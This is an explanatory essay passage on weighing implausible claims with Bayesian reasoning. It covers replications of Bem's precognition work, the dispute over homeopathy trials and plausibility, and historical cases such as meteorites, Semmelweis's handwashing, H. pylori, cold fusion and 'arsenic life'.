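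The reply also did not solve the problem of exploration. As with Jaynes and telepathy, ruling out luck supports the paranormal explanation only if there is no better one. *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, used simulations to show that four common liberties, such as choosing between two outcomes and adding participants after a disappointing result, could together raise the false-positive rate from 5 to 61 per cent. The chance of at least eight successes in nine experiments is about 1 in 3 billion at the lower rate and about 8 per cent at the higher one. Bem's Bayes factor therefore depends heavily on his not having taken such liberties, though these figures do not show that he took them in every experiment.

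Ritchie, Wiseman and French repeated Bem's word-practice experiment three times and found no effect. The journal that had published Bem's paper declined theirs because it did not publish replications. Galak and colleagues ran seven more experiments with 3,289 participants and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. In 2015, however, Bem and three co-authors combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and reported a small positive effect, with a Bayes factor of more than a billion. But selective reporting can bias many small studies in the same direction, and combining them does not remove that bias.

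The Transparent Psi Project (Kekecs and colleagues, 2023) tried to settle the matter by making such problems visible. Believers and sceptics agreed on the design before the study began. Ten laboratories then repeated Bem's first experiment, sending each result to a public record as it came in, while outside auditors checked the procedure. In 37,836 trials with erotic pictures, participants guessed correctly 49.89 per cent of the time.

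How much this counts against precognition depends on how strong precognition is supposed to be.

| Supposed true success rate | How many times more probable the result is under pure guessing |
|---|---|
| 53.07%, as Bem reported | About 10³³ |
| 51% | About 10,000 |
| 50.5% | About 15 |
| 50.1% | About 1.3 |

The project practically rules out an effect as large as Bem's in these conditions. No affordable experiment, including this one, could rule out an effect thirty times smaller, but Bem's results give no particular reason to believe in an effect that small. *The Future Failed* (2022), another large replication by Muhmenthaler, Dubravac and Meier, also found no evidence of precognition.

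### Do readers allow for implausibility?

Journalists could help by explaining why a surprising result deserves doubt, and Thompson and Radell tested whether this works. Their participants came from 47 countries, mostly through a website that pays people to take part in research, and just over half were students. Thompson and Radell randomly split them into six groups of 100, each of which read one version of the weight-loss article. In one of the versions about the telepathic therapy, the study's researchers said that the therapy had no basis in accepted science and that their positive result was "probably just a fluke".

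Readers of that version put the chance that the therapy had worked at 48.5 per cent on average, compared with 63.1 per cent without the explanation. Thompson and Radell report the effect as 0.42 standard deviations, though the averages and spreads in their table imply about 0.57. The share of sceptics, who put the chance at 30 per cent or less, rose from 16 to 37 per cent. A similar passage defending a plausible therapy, cognitive behavioural therapy, made little difference. Readers put the chance that this therapy had worked at 66.6 per cent with the passage and 69.2 per cent without it.

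The explanation therefore only partly worked. It brought the average back almost exactly to 47.8 per cent, the average for readers who had seen no result. Readers seem to have discounted the study without concluding that telepathic dieting was unlikely in the first place.

Thompson and Radell suspect that people give too much weight to the words "statistically significant". Their figures suggest that the prior was the bigger problem. Going from 47.8 to 63.1 per cent takes a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9, less than even a p-value of 0.05 can support. The calculation is rough because these are averages across different people, but the change was reasonable in size and started from too high a prior. Some participants may also have ignored what they knew about telepathy because the question asked them to answer "based on the information in the article".

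Experience with statistics made no clear difference. Among readers of the telepathy articles, its correlation with belief in the therapy was close to zero in two versions and only −0.13 in the one with the explanation. Belief in psychic powers had a much stronger correlation, at 0.43. A statistics course can teach what a p-value means, but students have to learn elsewhere how much evidence there is against telepathy.

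## Homeopathy and the dispute over trials of implausible treatments

The main evidence against homeopathy is basic chemistry, and doctors disagree about whether that chemistry should affect how they read trials. The German doctor Samuel Hahnemann devised homeopathy about two centuries ago. Its first principle, "like cures like", is that a substance that causes symptoms in a healthy person can treat the same symptoms in a sick one. A homeopath might give onion, which makes healthy eyes water, to a patient with hay fever. The second principle is that each round of dilution and hard shaking makes a remedy stronger.

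### What is in a 30C remedy

C stands for a hundredfold dilution, and a 30C remedy goes through 30 of them, for a total dilution of 100³⁰, or 10⁶⁰. Suppose the maker starts with one mole of a substance, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, in a litre of water. For table sugar, that is 342 grams. At each step the maker keeps a hundredth of the liquid and tops it up to a litre with fresh water.

| Remedy | Total dilution | Average number of original molecules left in the litre |
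|---|---|---|
| 6C | 10¹² | 600 billion |
| 12C | 10²⁴ | 0.6 |
| 15C | 10³⁰ | 0.0000006 |
| 30C | 10⁶⁰ | 6 × 10⁻³⁷ |

At 12C, the litre has slightly less than an even chance of containing any of the original substance. At 30C, a patient would have to drink about 1.7 × 10³⁶ litres, weighing about 800,000 times as much as the sun, to expect to swallow one molecule of it. Homeopaths reply that the water keeps a "memory" of what was in it.

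Some remedies are less dilute. *Efficacy of homoeopathic treatment* (Hamre, Glockmann and colleagues, 2023), a favourable review of six meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many trials), reports that only about a third of the trials used no remedy more dilute than 12C or its equivalent. The objection that the pill contains none of the original substance therefore doesn't apply to every trial, although a 6C or 7C remedy still contains far less than an effective dose of most drugs.

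### Evidence-based and science-based medicine

The evidence-based medicine movement ranks medical evidence by study design, with randomised trials and reviews of them near the top and reasoning from basic science near the bottom. Its followers want to know whether patients in good trials do better on homeopathic remedies than on a placebo. Supporters of science-based medicine say doctors must interpret trial results together with how plausible basic science made the treatment before the trial. They argue that chemistry makes it very unlikely that a 30C remedy works, so a positive trial is probably a false positive.

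The two approaches usually agree about new drugs, because laboratory and animal tests screen out the hopeless ones before any large trial. The surgeon David Gorski, writing on Science-Based Medicine, suggests that the founders of evidence-based medicine never imagined that anything as implausible as homeopathy would reach that stage. Quackometer's *Dr Peter Fisher and "Plausibility Bias"*, a sceptical blog post, similarly argues that evidence-based medicine assumes that prior probabilities are roughly constant.

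When priors are similar, ignoring them does little harm. If two drugs both start with odds of 1 to 3 of working, the one whose trials have the higher likelihood ratio is more likely to work. But if a drug starts at 1 to 3 and a homeopathic remedy at 1 to a million, and both have trials with a likelihood ratio of 20, the drug ends up with an 87 per cent chance of working and the remedy with 1 chance in 50,000.

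### Turner's implausibility argument

In its 2010 report on homeopathy, the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called the idea that extreme dilutions keep an imprint of a substance "scientifically implausible". It added that even if water had a memory, nobody could explain how a sugar pill would keep it. But the committee gave this implausibility no weight in deciding whether the remedies work. It relied on randomised trials instead, because some treatments had worked before anyone knew how.

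Turner (2017), in *Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's position*, thinks the committee threw away one of its best arguments. He reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. It is very implausible that there could be any mechanism by which the supposedly active part of a homeopathic remedy works.
2. If it is very implausible that there could be a mechanism for part of a treatment, that part is very unlikely to work.
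3. So the supposedly active part of a homeopathic remedy is very unlikely to work.

The argument concerns only the effect that dilution is supposed to give the pill. Patients may still feel better because they expect to, or because a homeopath has listened to them for an hour.

The critics' first premise is that we have good reason to think homeopathy has no mechanism, which is a much stronger claim than that we haven't found one. The committee's reply is good only against the weaker claim, since there was a time when nobody knew how aspirin worked either.

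The second premise is hard to deny. Anything that works must work somehow, so the chance that a remedy works cannot be higher than the chance that some mechanism for it exists, known or unknown. The argument therefore depends on the first premise.

Turner judges that premise with two tests adapted from the philosopher Jeremy Howick, who defends evidence-based medicine but allows that reasoning about mechanisms is sometimes strong evidence. The knowledge behind the reasoning must have no obvious gaps, and the reasoning must allow for the complexity of the body. Turner's model case is a trial that Leonard Leibovici published in the *British Medical Journal*'s 2001 Christmas issue. In 2000 Leibovici randomly divided 3,393 patients who had had bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996, and chose one group to receive prayers. That group had had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays,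 years before the prayers. We can reject prayer as the cause without listing every way it might work, because causes come before their effects.

Turner says only that the committee should have thought the case against homeopathy was this strong, given what it had said about the chemistry. The case does look strong for a 30C remedy. Some defenders suggest that the original substance leaves tiny structures in the water. These structures would have to survive 30 dilutions, record the remedy but not everything else the water has touched, last on a dry sugar pill, and then treat the illness. Even if each of these four steps had a generous 1 in 100 chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 1 in 100 million. The first premise is weaker for remedies that still contain some of the substance.

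Critics often go further and say that homeopathy *cannot* work. Turner quotes a 2009 article in which Michael Baum and Edzard Ernst wrote, "We should start from the premise that homeopathy cannot work." He points out that the argument is still valid if "impossible" replaces "very implausible" throughout, but critics then have to show that a mechanism is impossible, not just implausible. Somebody who takes "cannot" literally has a prior of zero, which no trial result could change.

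Gorski concedes that the dilution principle might be true, but he puts the odds at about 1 in 10⁶⁰, the dilution of a 30C remedy. That number measures how little of the substance is left, not how likely chemists are to be wrong about water. No amount of experience could justify that much confidence that they are right.

### What the trials found

Many trials have favoured homeopathy. Linde, Clausius and colleagues (1997), in *Are the clinical effects of homoeopathy placebo effects?*, pooled 89 trials and found that the odds of a good result were 2.45 times as high with homeopathy as with placebo. In the 26 higher-quality trials, they were 1.66 times as high.

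In 2005 Aijing Shang and colleagues tested whether bias could explain such results. They matched 110 homeopathy trials with 110 trials of conventional medicine for the same disorders and types of outcome. In both groups, smaller and lower-quality trials showed larger benefits, as one would expect if bias was inflating them. They then looked only at large trials of higher quality. In the eight such homeopathy trials, the odds of a poor outcome were 12 per cent lower than with placebo, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 19 per cent higher. In the six conventional trials, the odds were 42 per cent lower, and the interval excluded no effect. Shang and colleagues concluded that the homeopathy results were compatible with a placebo effect.

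The choice of those eight trials caused a long dispute. Lüdtke and Rutten (2008), in *The conclusions on the effectiveness of homeopathy highly depend on the set*, reanalysed all 21 homeopathy trials that Shang and colleagues had rated as higher quality. The pooled results showed 24 per cent lower odds of a poor outcome with homeopathy (p = 0.039). The result was still significant for the 14 largest trials but not for the 13 largest. The negative result for the eight largest depended mainly on one trial, which tested whether homeopathy prevented muscle soreness in 400 long-distance runners. Lüdtke worked for a foundation that funds research on homeopathy and Rutten was a homeopathic doctor, but their criticism is fair. Hamre and colleagues add that the trials were no longer carefully matched once only eight of homeopathy and six of conventional medicine were left. The confidence intervals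 for the two treatments also overlap, and chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between their estimated effects about one time in ten.

For anyone with a low prior, though, it hardly matters which set of trials is right. By the formula of Sellke and colleagues, a p-value of 0.039 corresponds to a Bayes factor of at most 2.9, even without bias. Lüdtke and Rutten themselves say that, from a Bayesian point of view, the probability that the remedies work stays much the same.

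*Evidence on the effectiveness of homeopathy for treating health conditions* (2015), by Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, assessed whether homeopathy works for particular conditions. It covered 176 studies from 57 systematic reviews and found no condition for which there was reliable evidence that homeopathy is effective. It excluded laboratory studies and did not use plausibility as a criterion. For some conditions the studies showed no advantage over placebo, and for others there was too little evidence to draw any conclusion. Someone who relied on trials alone would have to suspend judgement about the latter conditions, whereas chemistry counts against a 30C remedy whatever the condition.

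Homeopaths object most to the council's rule that a reliable trial needed at least 150 participants. The median homeopathy trial in Shang's analysis had 65, so most would not have met the rule. In *Australia's NHMRC publishes flawed report despite concerns raised during public consultation* (2015), the Homeopathy Research Institute agreed that there were few high-quality positive studies and that other teams needed to repeat them, but said the council should have named them as promising. The institute has a point, because a small trial provides weak evidence rather than none, and any cut-off treats a trial of 149 patients very differently from one of 150. But small trials are the easiest to leave unpublished when they show no benefit.

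Hamre and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2023. All five meta-analyses that reported a result for their full set of trials favoured homeopathy. Four also analysed high-quality trials separately, and three of those analyses favoured it too. Hamre and colleagues rated the evidence as "high" quality for individualised homeopathy, in which the homeopath chooses a remedy to suit all the patient's symptoms, and said that trial results gave governments no reason to act against homeopathy. But only three individualised trials met the high-quality standard, and the meta-analyses included no trial published after 2014.

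The six meta-analyses contain 310 results from 182 different trials, because some trials appear more than once. Of these results, 113 significantly favoured homeopathy and one significantly favoured placebo. If the remedies were useless and only chance was at work, we would expect about eight of each. So either some of the remedies work, or useless ones get positive results in published trials about 36 per cent of the time, for reasons such as poor blinding and unpublished failures. If the second explanation is right, a positive result in a published homeopathy trial has a likelihood ratio of at most 2.7.

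There is direct evidence that failed trials are missing from the published record. In *The body of evidence on homeopathy is rotten to the core*, Ernst (2022) quotes Gartlehner and colleagues' study of homeopathy trials since 2002. Almost 38 per cent of registered trials were unpublished, and 53 per cent of published randomised trials were unregistered. A quarter of the main outcomes differed from those in the register. The average benefit was 0.53 standard deviations in unregistered trials. In registered trials it was 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero.

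Hamre and colleagues give these two averages the other way round, which makes the registered trials look better. But a summary Gartlehner's team wrote for the BMJ also says that unregistered trials tended to have larger effects. The comparison covered only 19 trials, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

Another way to deal with missing trials is to estimate how many there are. The University of Marburg's *New Preprint on Uncovering Null Effects in Null Fields* (2023) describes an exchange that began when Sigurdson, Sainani and Ioannidis found an average benefit of 0.36 standard deviations in published homeopathy trials. They treated this average as a measure of bias in a field with no real effect. That assumes homeopathy does not work, so the average can't also be evidence that it doesn't. Erdfelder and colleagues instead used the same data to estimate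 both the true effect and the share of results that researchers publish only if they are significant. The University of Marburg gives their estimate of the true effect as 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.16. Their model simplifies by assuming one true effect for every remedy and illness, but it does not assume that this effect is zero.

### The charge of plausibility bias

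Homeopaths complain that critics look for such explanations only because they have already made up their minds. Rutten and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility and evidence*, call this "plausibility bias". They borrow a comparison with crosswords from the philosopher Susan Haack, in which our confidence in an answer should depend on its clue, on how well it fits the answers that cross it, and on how sure we are of those. In their version, the main entry is whether homeopathy works, and the crossing entries are about how it could. They think critics let doubts about the crossing entries stop them from judging the evidence for the main one fairly.

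Gorski accepts the crossword comparison but thinks it favours the critics. The crossing entries from chemistry, physics and biology are already filled in and fit one another, and a few weak trials are no reason to erase them all. Even the discovery that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers required no change to the laws of physics. Gorski says scientists would reconsider if homeopathy reproducibly cured an incurable disease, such as pancreatic cancer that has spread.

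Rutten and colleagues say they are confident partly because, in their practice, many patients who had not responded to other treatment improved after adding homeopathy. They describe this as Bayesian updating, and in principle it is. But suppose 70 per cent of such patients would improve anyway and 77 per cent would improve with a remedy that worked. Each improvement then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Thousands of patients would provide strong evidence only if the doctor knew the 70 per cent figure accurately, since any mistake in it affects every case.

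Peter Fisher, a homeopathic doctor who ran a hospital in London, and his colleagues argued that the same level of trial evidence should be enough for every treatment. Quackometer replies with the example of a child who reports a dog in the garden and then a tiger. A rustling bush is enough evidence for the dog, but a parent in southern England would want more before calling the police about the tiger.

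The charge of bias does apply to a critic who lets a low prior affect how he grades a trial. If he calls a study poor because he dislikes its result, and then combines the poor grade with a low prior, he has counted the implausibility twice. Reviewers can guard against this by grading the methods before they see the results or know which treatment the trial tested.

Schmidt (2020), in *The Need for Multidisciplinary Research within the History and Theory of Homeopathy*, makes the related complaint that Gorski and Steven Novella proposed science-based medicine as a stricter standard to keep homeopathy out after it had produced favourable trials. The complaint is fair against anyone who had promised to accept any trial result. But the objection that homeopathy is implausible is much older than the trials. Turner quotes the physician John Forbes, who in 1846 called the supposed mechanism "so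 gratuitous an outrage to human reason" that the mind recoils from it.

Some homeopaths also change the standard when trials go against them. *Dissemination of evidence-based homeopathy before Brazilian medical institutions* dismisses trials that gave every patient the same remedy, on the grounds that real homeopathy fits the remedy to the person. The NHMRC points out that individualised treatment can be tested too. A homeopath can choose a remedy for each patient, and a pharmacist then supplies either that remedy or an identical placebo at random.

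### Is a trial worth running?

Gorski and Novella argued in *Trends in Molecular Medicine* in 2014 that researchers should stop running clinical trials of treatments such as homeopathy and reiki, a form of "energy healing". Pulse, a news site for British GPs, reported that they want only biologically plausible treatments to reach clinical trials. In *Researching Magic* (2014), Novella argued that money, researchers and willing patients are limited, and that trials of less plausible treatments are less likely to find something that works. Small early studies often give false positives, which lead to larger studies, so it can take 10 to 20 years to show that a treatment is useless. Meanwhile, its sellers can say that scientists are taking it seriously. Novella says that the American government's centre for alternative medicine has spent billions of dollars on implausible treatments with nothing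 to show for it.

A useless remedy has a 5 per cent chance of passing even a perfectly run trial at the usual significance threshold, which is why trials of implausible treatments produce so many false positives. In Live Science's *Stop Testing 'Alternative' Treatments, Some Researchers Say*, Gorski says that "the likelihood of any positive result is so infinitesimally small", but that would be true only if trials never gave wrong results.

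Suppose a homeopathic remedy has a one-in-a-million chance of working, and that a trial would detect a real effect 80 per cent of the time.

| Chance that a useless remedy passes, for any reason | Likelihood ratio of a positive result | Chance that the remedy works if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 0.0016% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 0.08% |
| 1 in a million | 800,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 10 million | 8 million | 89% |

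Suppose a doctor puts the chance that a homeopathic remedy works at one in a million, and a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. A positive result would make the remedy more likely than not to work only if the trial's false positive rate were below 0.8 in a million. Nobody can guarantee a rate that low for a single trial, given the risk of fraud or broken blinding. A negative result from a trial with a 5 per cent false positive rate would lower the chance that the remedy works to about one in 5 million. Neither result would change what the doctor does, so the trial would be of almost no use to that doctor.

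The money could also do far more good in a trial of the new migraine pill, which had about a 70 per cent chance of working. That trial would be 700,000 times as likely to find an effective treatment as a trial of the homeopathic remedy. Even if the remedy had one chance in 1,000 of working, the pill trial would be 700 times as likely to find one.

Supporters of trials reply that accepted theory may be wrong, but the prior of one in a million already allows for that. One trial would not be enough to reveal the mistake, though several might. If three unconnected teams each ran a trial that a useless remedy had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, and the remedy passed all three, it would have a 99.8 per cent chance of working. This figure assumes that the teams share no source of error. Such trials would also be expensive.

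A better argument for trials is that many people already use these treatments. The NHMRC cites an estimate that Australians spend US$7.3 million a year on homeopathic medicines. Those users don't put the prior probability that a remedy works at one in a million. If someone who gave a remedy an even chance of working learned that it had failed a good trial, their credence should fall to about 17 per cent. A trial could therefore be useful to customers even if it is worthless to a chemist. But a poor trial may mislead customers, particularly if useless remedies pass about a third of the time.

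Trials also seem unlikely to settle disputes, since the NHMRC and Hamre's team still reached opposite conclusions after 182 of them. The Australian government commissioned a second review, Maurin, Rogers and colleagues' *Homeopathy for preventing and treating health conditions* (2024), less than ten years after the first. A new trial would be more likely to settle something if believers and sceptics agreed on its design and on what each result would mean, as they did for the test of Bem's precognition experiment.

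### Laboratory evidence first

In March 2026 Ernst proposed a compromise. He thinks that refusing ever to test unconventional ideas is dogmatic, but that testing everything wastes resources. He therefore argues that supporters of a highly improbable treatment should produce strong laboratory evidence, such as a biochemical or physiological effect that other researchers can reproduce, before anyone tries it on patients.

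Laboratory experiments can directly test the doubtful claim that a 30C remedy differs from plain water. If it does, laboratories should be able to detect the difference without recruiting patients, and they can repeat the experiment many times. Suppose several unconnected laboratories ran a blind test that would succeed 90 per cent of the time if the effect was real and 1 time in 100,000 if it was not. Success would have a likelihood ratio of 90,000 and would raise a prior of one in a million to about 8 per cent. The remedy might still do nothing for patients, but a clinical trial would no longer be a waste of money.

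Homeopathy has not yet passed such a test. Rutten and colleagues cite a 2007 review of 67 laboratory experiments on high dilutions. The review found some effect in nearly three quarters of the experiments that had been repeated, but no positive result that every team could reproduce. Rutten and colleagues still count this research in homeopathy's favour, so Ernst's rule would do little to settle the dispute unless both sides agreed in advance on the experiment, who would run it and what result would be enough.

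## Implausible claims that proved true, and those that did not

Homeopaths often answer demands like Ernst's by appealing to history. Experts once scoffed at people who said that stones fall from the sky, that doctors should wash their hands or that bacteria cause ulcers, and the experts were wrong. Deming has the same worry when he warns against using Sagan's maxim to protect orthodoxy. As an argument, the historical objection has three steps:

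1. Experts gave some past claims a very low probability, and those claims proved true.
2. Experts today set their priors in much the same way.
3. So nobody should trust a very low prior today.

The conclusion does not follow from the first two steps, because a claim with a low prior can still be true. Someone who gives each of 100 claims a 1 per cent chance expects one of them to be true. The objection works only if the experts' priors were too low for the evidence they had, or if dismissed claims have proved true more often than those priors imply.

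### Stones from the sky

In 1794 the German physicist Ernst Chladni argued that lumps of stone and iron fall to Earth from space and form fireballs on the way down. In *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research*, Marvin (2007) explains that his claim contradicted the firm beliefs that rocks do not fall from the sky and that space beyond the Moon contains no small bodies. Newton had supported the second belief by arguing that the planets could keep moving so regularly only if space were almost empty.

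Scientists also had reasonable grounds for doubt. Rubin (2022), in *The Recognition of Meteorites and Ice Ages*, points out that they rarely saw a fall, that nobody could predict or reproduce one, and that people also reported falls of blood, milk and flesh. Many supposed "thunderstones" had turned out to be fossils or prehistoric axe heads. But no telescope of the time could have detected a small stone in space, so the failure to see one was almost no evidence against Chladni. He had also collected 18 strikingly similar reports of falls from different countries and centuries. A fair prior in 1794 might have been about 1 in 100, and 1 in a million would have been far too low.

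Some critics were certain that implausible reports were false. After stones fell around Barbotan in south-west France in 1790, a mayor and his deputy certified that at least 300 people had seen them fall. Pierre Berthelon, who edited a scientific journal, called the event "a physically impossible phenomenon".

The chemist Edward Howard supplied much better evidence in 1802. He analysed four stones reported to have fallen in Italy, Yorkshire, Bohemia and India, and found grains of iron mixed with nickel in all of them, unlike any known rock. Suppose that 1 in 20 stones wrongly reported as falling would contain such metal, which is generous to the sceptics. The chance of all four containing it by coincidence would then be 1 in 160,000, so a prior of 1 in 100 would rise to odds of about 1,600 to 1. A fault in Howard's methods could have affected all four results, but the French chemist Louis-Nicolas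 Vauquelin got similar results from stones he analysed himself.

On 26 April 1803 nearly 3,000 stones fell near L'Aigle in Normandy. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot went to investigate and reported in July. He mapped the stones over an ellipse 10 kilometres long and 4 wide. He also established that local people had owned no such stones before the explosion, and that nearby mines and ironworks contained nothing like them.

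According to Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*, hardly anyone believed that meteorites came from beyond the Earth before L'Aigle, and nearly everyone did afterwards. Marvin describes a more gradual change. Howard's work had already convinced leading scientists in England, France and Germany that stones fall, and L'Aigle won over the last sceptics. But for decades afterwards, many scientists thought the stones formed in the atmosphere or came from volcanoes on the Moon. Scientists accepted the falls about nine years after Chladni's book, but took much longer to accept his explanation of them.

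After a meteorite fell in Connecticut in December 1807, Thomas Jefferson wrote in a letter of 15 February 1808 that we should not deny everything we cannot explain, but that facts unlike anything in the known laws of nature need "proofs proportioned to their difficulty". He recommended weighing the testimony against earlier observations and the errors of our senses. A popular story has him saying that he would sooner believe two Yankee professors had lied than that stones fell from heaven, but Monticello's *Who is the liar now?* traces that remark to an 1874 speech by the son of one of the professors.

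This is good advice, and close to Laplace's. But Jefferson wrongly treated the question as open years after Howard, Vauquelin and Biot had published strong evidence.

### Handwashing in Vienna

In the 1840s Vienna's main maternity hospital had two clinics, one staffed by doctors and medical students and the other by midwives. From 1841 to 1846 about 10 per cent of mothers died in the doctors' clinic and 4 per cent in the midwives', mostly of childbed fever. The day a woman arrived usually determined which clinic took her, so the two groups of patients were probably similar.

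In March 1847 a colleague of the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy. His body showed the same damage as the bodies of the dead mothers. Semmelweis concluded that students were carrying something from corpses to women in labour, and in May he made the students wash their hands in chlorinated lime. In 1848 only 45 of 3,556 mothers in the doctors' clinic died (1.3 per cent), about the same rate as in the midwives' clinic.

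Nobody had yet shown that germs cause disease, and many doctors blamed childbed fever on bad air. But bad air should have affected neighbouring clinics alike, and doctors knew that a cut during a dissection could kill. Alexander Gordon in Aberdeen and Oliver Wendell Holmes in Boston had already argued that doctors and midwives carried the fever between patients. A fair prior that handwashing would work would have been about 1 in 10. Even a sceptic who saw a 1 in 20 chance that the gap between the clinics would have closed at that moment for some other reason should then have put the odds that handwashing worked at about 2 to 1 in favour.

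Doctors may well have resisted Semmelweis's claim partly out of pride, as the usual story says, because accepting it meant admitting that they had killed their patients. But Semmelweis also made his case badly. Colleagues announced his early results, and he published no full account until a book dated 1861. He insisted that decaying animal matter caused every case of the fever, which went well beyond his evidence. Some doctors did listen, including Gustav Michaelis in Kiel, who introduced chlorine washing within about a year. Most accepted the idea only after Joseph Lister's work on antiseptic surgery in 1867 and Louis Pasteur's identification of a bacterium responsible for the fever in 1879. Because of this delay of some 30 years, the case supports the historical objection much better than meteorites do.

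### Bacteria and ulcers

A more recent case, that of stomach ulcers, began in 1979, when Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a stomach sample. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) describes how Warren and a young doctor, Barry Marshall, then studied 100 patients and found the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers. If half the patients carried the bacteria regardless of ulcers, all 13 would have them by chance in about one in 8,000 studies. But the result could not show whether the bacteria caused ulcers or merely settled in damaged stomachs.

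Most doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and they had evidence that acid caused ulcers. Kimball Atwood, writing on Science-Based Medicine, notes that acid-reducing treatments healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, compared with about 30 per cent for a placebo. But the ulcers usually returned when patients stopped treatment, so acid was probably not the whole explanation.

Other proposals that infections cause mysterious diseases had a mixed record. Researchers found bacteria behind Legionnaires' disease and Lyme disease, but have not found any that cause rheumatoid arthritis. Early in the twentieth century, some psychiatrists removed patients' teeth and colons because they thought bacteria caused insanity. Before Marshall and Warren's study, a prior of 1 to 10 per cent would have been reasonable for the claim that bacteria cause most ulcers.

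*The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer* (Weintraub, 2010) tells the popular version of Marshall's story, in which a medical elite did not want to hear that it was wrong. This is partly true. An Australian conference accepted 59 of 67 submissions in 1983 but rejected Marshall's. Walter Peterson, a sceptic, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot" and called his opponents the "Acid Mafia". Despite the title, Marshall did not give himself an ulcer. Thagard reports that he swallowed the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, which cleared up by itself.

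Bacteriologists quickly accepted that the bacteria lived in the stomach, since they could see and grow them. The claim about ulcers took longer to gain acceptance because it needed trials. In one, reported in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84 per cent of patients who still had the bacteria and 21 per cent of those who did not. Critics replied that bismuth, which some patients had taken, might heal ulcers in another way. In 1993 an Austrian team gave all its patients a drug to reduce stomach acid and gave some of them antibiotics as well, without bismuth. Ulcers returned in 85 per cent of the patients who did not get antibiotics and 2 per cent of those who did.

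In February 1994 a panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection. That was ten years after Marshall and Warren published their study, but only a year after the Austrian trial dealt with the main objection. Most of the delay was the time it took to produce good evidence.

Steven Novella argued on Science-Based Medicine that if good trials had shown that antibiotics cured ulcers before anyone knew about the bacteria, doctors should have used them. Atwood doubts that such trials could have happened by accident, because curing the infection takes several drugs at once, and doctors would have had to know which bacteria they were fighting. Atwood is right about the practical difficulty, but it does not undermine Novella's point about how to treat the results.

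### Three claims that failed

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had used a palladium electrode to pass an electric current through heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen, and said the apparatus gave off more heat than chemistry could explain. Atomic nuclei repel each other strongly, so physicists had good reason to think fusion would be far too rare to notice under those conditions, and to give the claim a prior probability below 1 in 10,000.

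The key test of cold fusion was to look for neutrons. Ordinary deuterium fusion that produces one watt of heat should also release nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who stayed beside the jar for an hour. Fleischmann and Pons reported millions of times fewer, and other laboratories found neither the neutrons nor the extra heat. Defenders suggested an unknown kind of fusion that releases hardly any neutrons, but that adds a second improbable claim to the first. A research programme funded by Google tried again and in 2019 reported no evidence of cold fusion.

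The French immunologist Jacques Benveniste had made an equally surprising claim in *Nature* in 1988. His team reported that a solution of antibodies still affected white blood cells after being diluted so much that no antibody molecule could be left, as if the water retained a trace of them. The prior probability of this was about as low as that of a 30C homeopathic remedy working, for the same chemical reasons. *Nature*'s editor, John Maddox, published the paper on condition that he could send investigators to Benveniste's laboratory.

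Someone had to count the affected cells under a microscope, so the key test was whether the effect still appeared when the person counting did not know which samples contained the diluted antibodies. The investigators put the code identifying the samples in an envelope and taped it to the ceiling. In the strictly blinded experiments that followed, the effect disappeared. Benveniste compared the visit to a witch hunt, but he did not produce a result that independent laboratories could reliably repeat.

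In December 2010, *Science* published a report that a bacterium from a Californian lake could use arsenic instead of phosphorus, even in its DNA. All known life needs phosphorus. Arsenic is chemically similar, which made the idea worth considering. But chemists expected DNA built with arsenic to fall apart almost at once in water, so even a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 would have been high.

The bacteria grew when the researchers gave them arsenic and no added phosphorus. But the biologist David Sanders, quoted in Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025), says the arsenic supply was contaminated with phosphate, a form of phosphorus. If so, the bacteria would have grown whether or not they could use arsenic, and their growth was hardly evidence for the claim. The key test was to purify the DNA and look for arsenic in it. Astronomy's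 *Science retracts controversial ‘arsenic life’ paper* reports that other teams did this with the same strain by July 2012 and found no arsenic built into the DNA.

*Science* retracted the paper in July 2025. The journal did not allege fraud, but it now retracts papers whose experiments do not support their main conclusions. Most of the paper's authors objected. One of them, Ariel Anbar, told Retraction Watch that they had answered the contamination charge in 2011 and that the later studies had not faithfully reproduced their conditions. He said the data could be interpreted in several ways, one of which conflicts with well-established chemistry. That conflict is a reason to prefer the other interpretations until someone finds arsenic in the DNA. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* in 2010, asked why the authors had not done the obvious experiments in the years since.

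Novella thinks failed claims follow a pattern in which early evidence is weak, stricter tests are negative, and supporters then make excuses. He sees this pattern in phrenology and N-rays, a form of radiation that a French physicist thought he had discovered in 1903. The evidence for meteorites and for bacteria as a cause of ulcers grew stronger as tests improved. We can't use this difference to judge a claim before the stricter tests are done, but it is a good reason to do them.

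### Why vindications are easier to remember

Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize, but few people could name a doctor who wrongly blamed another disease on bacteria. Textbooks include vindicated outsiders and leave out most of the failed ones. Suppose experts dismissed 1,000 claims over two centuries, and that the ten that proved true all became famous, along with only five of the failures.

| | All dismissed claims | Famous ones |
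|---|---|---|
| Proved true | 10 | 10 |
| Proved false | 990 | 5 |
| Share that proved true | 1% | 67% |

An expert who had given each of the 1,000 claims a 1 per cent chance of being true would have been exactly right on average. Someone who knew only the famous cases would wrongly think that dismissed claims are usually true.

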